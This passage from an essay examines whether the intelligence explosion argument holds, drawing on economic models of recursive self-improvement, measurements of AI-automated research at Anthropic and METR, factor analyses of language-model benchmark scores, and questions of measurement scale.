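If G explodes and the result is a world full of extremely good programmers that can do nothing else, that world would be strange, but it would hardly be the Singularity. The argument's interest therefore depends on the fourth step.

Chalmers says that how far different capacities rise together is a substantive open question. He thinks a self-amplifying capacity is more likely to bring scientific ability than happiness, and he expects measured intelligence to correlate better with calculating ability than with wisdom. He also warns that a correlation found among people may not hold among machines. He lists solving social problems, waging war and making peace among the abilities that might not improve.

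He replies that G need not correlate with H directly, as long as it correlates with the ability to build systems that have H. A great athletics coach may be a slow runner. Similarly, a machine with no gift for diplomacy might design one that is good at it. Even if the main line of machines improved only at design, those machines could build others with the capacities that people want.

This widens the argument considerably, but it is much more convincing for capacities that can be reliably tested. A coach can time a runner with a stopwatch, and a machine that designs programmers can run their programs to see whether they work. A machine designing a wise adviser would need a way to recognise wise advice, which might be nearly as hard as giving it.

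The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. In his 2012 reply to the commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This is a fair answer, and it suits the second version of the argument well because H is by definition something people care about, but it doesn't show that H would explode.

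The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that machines would lack understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument works just as well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence". That reply is too quick, because someone can understand a great deal, as historians do, without being able to build anything that understands more. Anyone who replaces G with another capacity has to show that having more of it helps in making systems with more of it, which is far more plausible for programming than for understanding in general.

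The best test came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who suggested applying the same reasoning to education. Suppose we taught a "superteacher" to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Schools have trained teachers for centuries without one, so the reasoning must fail somewhere. Chalmers suggested that we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, because the human brain has limits. A defender can reply that machine design differs from teaching in both respects.

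The example also shows how the fourth step could fail. Even if the explosion took place and each generation was better than the last at training teachers of teachers, the pupils at the end of the line might still know no more chemistry than pupils do now. Chalmers says he suspects that enough capacities go together in machines to make an explosion interesting, but his paper contains no measurements to support this.

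### When only AI research has to improve

A narrower version of the defence relies on only one capacity. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle begin with a system far below the human level overall, provided it could design better systems. So let G be skill at AI research. A company with machines that had this skill could start Good's loop even if the machines could not write a poem or fold a shirt.

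Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turned this version into an economic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is the Singularity in Chalmers's strict sense. They ask instead whether there will be a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

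They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Using algorithmic efficiency largely solves the problem of weighing a researcher's skills against one another, because it measures the product of the research instead. It also has a true zero, so ratios make sense.

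Gains in efficiency affect further gains through two loops. In the first, past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one.

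To see why the threshold is one, suppose efficiency doubles. If the yearly improvement also doubles, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The rate falls if the improvement less than doubles and rises if it more than doubles.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly increases new improvements by 0.4 per cent. It also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent rise in capability increases new improvements by 0.8 per cent. The direct loop then has a strength of 0.4, and the loop through capability has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, and growth fizzles out unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that each 1 per cent rise in capability increases new improvements by 1.4 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and growth accelerates without more researchers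 or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Even if machines did all the research, progress could still slow down because ideas become harder to find or because something else runs short, such as computing power for experiments, good data, or human judgment about which experiments are worth doing. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first loop on its own is well below the threshold.

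They also made a rough estimate of where AI stands, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI gives each model a single score for its capabilities. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. So in September 2026 they judged that the loops were too weak to sustain acceleration but were getting stronger, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

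The index brings a single number back into the argument. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities are hard to measure and that the common measures have flaws. This doesn't defeat the narrow version, because the right weights for its purposes are those that best predict how useful a model is in AI research. Which weights those are is a factual matter, at least in principle, unlike how much poetry counts towards intelligence. But a general index may not use those weights, so it may give a poor estimate of the loop.

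### How much of the research machines do

Good measurements of AI's part in AI research are scarce. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned that the available data came mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work companies have automated. They proposed other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital.

Anthropic has published the most figures about itself. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and tools in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This need not make development five or more times as fast, because people's reviews of the code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code took 40 per cent of a project's time and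 now takes none, the other 60 per cent remains, so the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast.

In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5.

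This is a striking change in six months, but the index has weaknesses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company rated itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic itself pointed to the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge AI's work. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A firm could hand a quarter of its tasks to machines and gain little speed if people then spent the time saved checking the results.

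Something like this seems to happen at Anthropic. The company found in a later study of its own workforce, summarised in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, that its AI agents' working hours overtook those of its staff in March 2026. Yet the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in the spring, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

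The best evidence about speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk, and for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before machines did all of it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

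Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other doubts. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

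In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust such polls as evidence of an explosion.

METR's own figure also deserves some caution, because outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up might show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched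 his own, and that METR did not think AI could yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

Even if the figure is right, progress at twice the old speed is not a self-sustaining acceleration. A factory that doubles its output by installing better machines will not necessarily double it again. For the loop to sustain itself, each gain must produce the next without more people or chips, but Anthropic has been adding computing power throughout. METR saw no evidence of anything that would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

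METR warned that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because they cover work whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economy in which AI rapidly improves at narrow research tasks like these while its broader abilities lag behind. Good's loop would then be running at full speed, even though machines might still be worse than people at managing a school or settling a strike.

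## Whether abilities in fact rise and fall together

Machines that keep improving at AI research may or may not also improve at running a school. If mental abilities rise together, progress in one is evidence of progress in the rest, and examiners who weight the abilities differently will still rank most systems alike. If the abilities vary independently, a single score leaves out most of what people want to know. Psychologists have studied whether abilities rise together in people for more than a century, and since 2023 researchers have applied the same methods to AI models.

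### How a general factor comes out of test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give the average correlation between such tests as 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means they don't rise or fall together. If vocabulary and arithmetic scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, then of any two people, the one with the larger vocabulary is also better at arithmetic about two times in three.

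To summarise many tests, researchers convert each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between test-takers, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would increase the variation.

Suppose there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. The best weights are then equal, and the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

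(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 10 per cent, the same as a single test contributes.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. In people, the general factor, called *g*, typically explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in test scores.

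A correlation of this size makes the choice of weights less important. Of the two examiners who disagreed about systems A and B, one weighted memory, arithmetic and planning equally, and the other put 60 per cent of the weight on planning. If the three abilities were unrelated and scores followed bell curves, the examiners would agree on who ranked higher in about 84 per cent of all pairs of test-takers. With correlations of 0.5, they would agree in about 91 per cent, and most of their remaining disagreements would concern people whose totals were close.

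Human *g* also has the features that make temperature an important measure. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a review of this research, the complexity scientist David Krakauer (2026) reports that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. They also predict job performance, education and health. Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow Gardner in describing the correlations among human intellectual skills as poor, but this is hard to reconcile with an average correlation near 0.5. They argue more carefully that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. In people, *g* leaves about half the variance unexplained, so someone can be a brilliant novelist and still be unable to read a map.

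### A common factor without a common cause

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. The correlations between abilities don't prove this, because they can also arise without such an energy.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general intelligence behind them. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated elements, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, although nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

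In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from explanations, and a child who reasons well works out the meanings of more words. Suppose, as a simplification, that each point of vocabulary adds a quarter of a point to reasoning, and each point of reasoning adds a quarter of a point to vocabulary. Two abilities that began uncorrelated would then have a correlation of 2 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47.

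Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a thing in the head that makes people good at tests. A cost-of-living index, for example, is a summary that rises when rents and food prices rise but does not cause them to rise.

The cause matters a lot for an intelligence explosion, though not for ranking minds, since the summary works whatever the cause. If one underlying capacity drove every ability, an engineer who raised it would raise them all. In Thomson's model, improving one element helps only with the tasks that draw on it. Mutualism falls somewhere in between, since raising vocabulary by one point in the example eventually adds about 0.27 points to reasoning.

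### What studies of AI models found

Factor analysis needs many test-takers, and until recently there were too few language models worth testing. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tests. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33 per cent of the variance that the tests had in common. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

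That result is weaker evidence against a general factor than it seems. The three factors correlate with each other about as strongly as ordinary human tests do, so there could be a general factor above them, as there is in the usual model of human abilities. A sample of 29 is also small for this kind of study.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and had 591 after removing near-duplicates. They scored each model on 12 sets of questions covering reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between the sets was positive, and the average was 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that the better of two models on one test is also better on another about three times in four. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Looser rules for removing near-duplicates,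 which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

Still, the language models did not reproduce the human pattern. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors under the general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but that structure gave impossible results, and a single factor fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus one for knowledge and reading, with links between three pairs of similar tests. They added one of those links only after seeing how the statistical model fitted. Surprisingly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, though both sets were short, so this may be partly noise.

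They also gave reasons the factor might look stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests give steadier scores. Among the shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests involved spatial ability, and a narrower range of tests tends to produce a larger general factor. For this reason they called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

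Several later analyses also found one dominant dimension. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across eight kinds of Danish-language task. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one in a broad collection of recent benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in scores published by the firm Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer found one in scores collected mainly from companies' own reports.

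| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM | Factor analysis | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
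| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Krakauer's 90 per cent comes from only five tests, where the first component would account for 20 per cent of the variation even if the tests were unrelated, and chance would raise that figure in such a small sample. To measure the effect of chance, he shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between tests. The first component exceeded about 41 per cent in only one shuffle in twenty, so 90 per cent is far above what chance would produce. Epoch AI covered a wider range of tasks, including video and computer use, which is probably one reason its figure is lower. It also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

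The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement over how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need different ones. Until such a set exists for AI, a large general factor may partly reflect what benchmark designers like to test.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI also found a second component, barely larger than chance would produce. Models score highly on it if they are good at long practical tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

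Epoch AI used this finding to compare two explanations of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that raises it improves its model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but companies invest in all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics without further investment.

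The contingent world resembles Thomson's model, with company spending as the source of the overlap. Critics of the Singularity could accept every correlation in the table and still say that companies are improving many separate skills at once. Progress could be just as fast in that world, but it would depend on continued spending on each skill.

Krakauer looked for narrower groups of abilities by removing the first component from his five tests and examining the correlations that remained. Competition mathematics correlated positively with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. Most of the other correlations were negative, which he took as evidence of trade-offs between abilities.

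The grouping is interesting, but the method itself produces most of the negative correlations. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from that pupil's five marks, some of the remaining numbers must be negative whenever others are positive. With five tests of equal weight, the correlations between the remaining scores must average about −0.25, even if no ability interferes with any other. Krakauer's tests had nearly equal weights, and his correlations averaged −0.24.

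### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of Good's loop, turns the general component into a score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model one number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is:

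score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If its capability is 2 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, then *x* is 1 and the expected score is 73 per cent. When the slope is steep, a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score.

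A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them. For example, an old model and a new one can be compared if a model from the period between them has scores on both an easy benchmark used for the old one and a hard benchmark used for the new one.

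Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit size. Epoch AI does this in its published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This calculation would produce one number per model even if abilities had nothing to do with one another, so the index alone isn't proof that a general ability exists. The evidence is that the formula reproduces the scores fairly well, accounting for 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This is a weak test, because the formula had already used those results. Better evidence comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The capability numbers predict it more accurately than scores on most single benchmarks do.

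The index also has the problem of weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its influence, just as splitting planning into three tests changed the winner between A and B. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. The weights therefore depend partly on which tests people have built and run. This matters little when the tests correlate strongly, but it can easily decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

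### Old models and new ones

The general factor in AI models could arise because later models are better at almost everything. Vocabulary and shoe size correlate strongly across a primary school for a similar reason, since older children know more words and have bigger feet. Within one class, where the children are about the same age, the correlation nearly disappears. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, but warns that almost any test will rank models the same way if they are far apart in time. The rankings may differ for models from a short period.

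To test whether the general factor only reflects newer models beating older ones, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and subtracted the trend. The general component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90, and every correlation between tests stayed positive, so release date does not fully explain the general factor.

He also looked at models released close together. Among seven released from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on the five tests. Among seven released from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77 per cent. He interpreted this as a real decline in the general factor as companies began to specialise. He may be right, but with seven models in each group, one or two unusual models could produce much of the difference. The later models also scored higher, and scores near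 the top of a test have less room to differ. He had the scores he needed for only four models released after September 2024, too few to establish whether a second factor had appeared.

Even within one period, models differ greatly in size and cost. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. A large, expensive model usually beats a small, cheap one from the same month at most tasks. These differences make it easier to rank a period's models as a whole by a single number, but not the few leading models that people most want to compare.

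Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another in estimated capability, whereas the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. They estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65, o3's at 2.51 and GPT-4's at 1.60. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 1, their formula predicts scores of about 54, 50 and 29 per cent. If o3 were unusually good at that benchmark and scored five points higher than predicted, it would beat GPT-5, but GPT-4 would have to score about 25 points higher than predicted to do the same.

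Such specialisation does occur. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. Someone buying a model for coding could reasonably rank similar models in the opposite order from someone buying one for image analysis.

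The ranking of models can change even within one test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 puzzles that required completing a pattern of letters and symbols. With eight answers to choose from, GPT-5 solved 54 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56 per cent. When the models had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 solved 60.5 per cent and Claude solved 38.5 per cent. The researchers had switched off Claude's extended reasoning because Claude performed worse with it on, so the result depends on the settings as well as the answer format.

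A single score is therefore a very good way to tell generations of models apart, and a fairly good way to tell apart models of different sizes. It is least reliable for models of similar ability, just as a single fitness score is least reliable for people who are about equally fit. If machines differed from people only in the way that successive generations of models differ from each other, the incoherence objection would be weak.

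### People and machines on one scale

The studies above compare models with other models. A correlation within one group, however strong, does not show that the same pattern holds between groups. Suppose two people and two models take a test of visual puzzles and a test of science.

| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 30 |
| Bob | 90 | 50 |
| Model 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 80 |

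Bob is the better of the two people on both tests, and Model 2 is the better of the two models on both, so either group alone fits perfectly on a single scale. But both people did better than both models at puzzles and worse at science, and across all four test-takers the correlation between the tests is about −0.6.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to place people on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single index can rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

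The lab did make a version with one scale, but only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. That amounts to giving the abilities they test a weight of zero, which a critic would hardly accept as neutral. The lab calls a single axis for people and machines "arguably quite objectionable". It then gave every test-taker four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The four scores predicted held-out results much better than one score did.

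As of late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge. On GPQA's hardest questions, the best model scored 94.6 per cent and experts in the field scored 81.2. The lab cautions that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. On abstract puzzles, models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. On long practical tasks, they were about level with skilled non-specialists. By these figures, neither models nor humans were ahead on everything.

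The numbers are unreliable because the lab had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at everything, and that each new release of a model probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles. The assumption about experts is doubtful, since a professor of chemistry may be worse than a teenager at visual puzzles.

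Another problem with a shared scale is that the same score may mean different things for people and models. Haznitrama and colleagues found such a difference in a memory game where players open boxes to look for hidden tokens and have to avoid boxes they already know are empty. Eleven people played well from memory and almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. Models had the full record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score with pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information.

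The researchers also checked whether the same versions of the tasks were hard for people and for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resemble one another. The other eight models showed no similarity or tended to do relatively well where people did badly. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but the two models that resembled people were strong ones, so the difference may shrink as models improve.

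Tools complicate the comparison further. Krakauer argues that testing a model without its usual software is like testing an educated person without letting them write anything down. A chemist with a calculator and a library might also close some of the gap in scientific knowledge. Anyone comparing people and models has to specify which tools each may use, and the two are likely to gain different amounts from the same tools.

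### Data that could settle it

The most useful missing data would come from giving a wide range of tests to a large group of people and a set of models, with every person and model taking every test. Researchers would need the answers to individual questions, because averages don't show whether people and models fail on the same ones. The tests would need to include spatial problems, unfamiliar practical tasks and dealing with other people, and none could be chosen because people or models do well or badly on it.

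Researchers could then fit a single scale to half of the tests and use it to predict whether a person or a model would win each contest between them on the other half. If the scale predicted most of these contests correctly, whichever half it was fitted to, defenders would have good evidence for a common measure. If it ranked people against people and models against models well, but did no better than chance at comparing people with models, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be right about the comparison that matters for the Singularity. The result might also change over time, because a model that came to outperform people on all these tests would rank first on any sensible scale.

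To find out whether models have one underlying ability, as in Epoch AI's deep world, researchers would have to run an experiment. They could train several copies of a model, each on a different skill with the same amount of computing power, and test them all on tasks unlike anything in their training. Epoch AI notes that outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so companies would probably have to run this experiment themselves or open their records. If training in mathematics also produced large gains in reading maps and settling disputes, one underlying ability might well be growing. If each copy improved only at its own skill, the general factor would mostly reflect how many skills companies had trained their models in.

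## Whether intelligence can grow by measurable amounts

Even if one underlying ability were growing in AI models, a ranking could not show that the growth was explosive. Suppose a tennis player climbs from 64th in the world to 32nd, 16th and 8th in successive years. Her ranking number halves each year, but that does not mean she becomes twice as good each year. The gap in skill between 64th and 32nd might be much smaller than the gap between 16th and 8th. Calling a system "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale, as does calling growth "exponential", which means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time.

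The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this problem in 2016 as an objection to the Singularity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his point that growth may look exponential on one measure but linear on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

### What a new scale leaves alone

Hutter gives an example from chess. Perfect play is possible in principle, since a large enough computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Suppose that perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and that at each time *t* between 0 and 1 the best program has an intelligence of *t*. The score then rises steadily towards 1. But if the score is defined as 1/(1 − intelligence), the same programs' scores rise towards infinity as *t* approaches 1.

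| Time | Score *t* | Score 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

Both scores put the programs in the same order, so if order is all we know, neither score is more correct. The programs also play the same games at the same times whichever score we use.

Any rescaling that keeps the order never changes which of two systems ranks higher or the date on which machines pass a given threshold, such as the world champion's level. It can change every growth rate, and if the new scale has a ceiling, as the middle column does, it can also remove the infinity.

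The claim that machines will overtake people therefore survives, provided that intelligence can be ranked at all. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that if the Singularity is just the moment when machines pass people, the growth leading up to it may be linear or even slower. The claim that intelligence will explode, however, requires that it grow by measurable amounts.

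Physicists have met infinities of this kind before. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that the one at the centre did not. Ord gives a similar example from engineering. If a machine stops making mistakes, the average time it runs before making one goes to infinity, but its reliability only reaches 100%.

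Hutter thinks the steady scale is more plausible for chess, because a program that scores *t* + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one that scores *t*. But near the maximum score, a small gain can make a large difference. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about one project in 23,000. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish more than a third of them. On the scale that goes to infinity, these machines score 100 and 1,000, which reflects the difference better than 0.99 and 0.999 do. Hutter allows that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a minute advantage might decide who survives, as split seconds decide races.

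### How much room there is above people

If intelligence has an upper limit, an intelligence explosion may not be able to go far. For example, nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never loses, and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, has a maximum value of one. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, treats intelligence as an ideal that real minds approximate. For a singularity, he requires each generation of machines to be a better approximation than the last, by a percentage that never falls. He doubts that people are far enough below the ideal to allow more than a few such steps. Whether he is right depends on how far below it they are. If people are halfway to the ideal, machines can improve by 10 per cent per generation for only seven generations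 before the next would have to exceed it. If people are at a thousandth of 1 per cent of the ideal, there is room for 120 generations.

Part of this difficulty comes from the scale, because percentage growth must end on any scale that has a maximum. A better way to discuss the room for improvement is to ask what a more intelligent mind could do. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game with unfair rules, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. These limits still leave much that people cannot yet do, such as curing most cancers or designing a cheap fusion reactor.

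### Points and minutes

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon show how much measured growth in AI capability depends on the unit. The index is in points, and the horizon is in minutes of a skilled person's working time. The horizons below come from METR's January 2026 table.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
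| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the index rose by 24 points and the horizon grew 61-fold, so the horizon doubled about once for every four points on the index. The index gained about 0.9 points a month up to o3 and 0.7 a month afterwards, which looks like steady progress or a slight slowdown. For the same models, the horizon gained about 5 minutes a month up to o3 and 23 a month afterwards, which looks like an explosion.

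To measure a horizon, METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *T*))

*T* is the time a person takes, *H* is the model's horizon, and *b* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 73 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 27 per cent of four-hour tasks.

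This is the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with logarithms of time in place of capability and difficulty. A point on the index therefore corresponds to a fraction of a doubling in the horizon. The horizons appear to grow explosively mainly because METR reports them in minutes rather than in logarithms of minutes.

The test results can't show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. Someone could replace every capability number *C* in Epoch AI's formula with eᶜ, do the same to the difficulties and adjust the formula to match. The new formula would predict the same scores, but linear growth in the old numbers would be exponential growth in the new ones.

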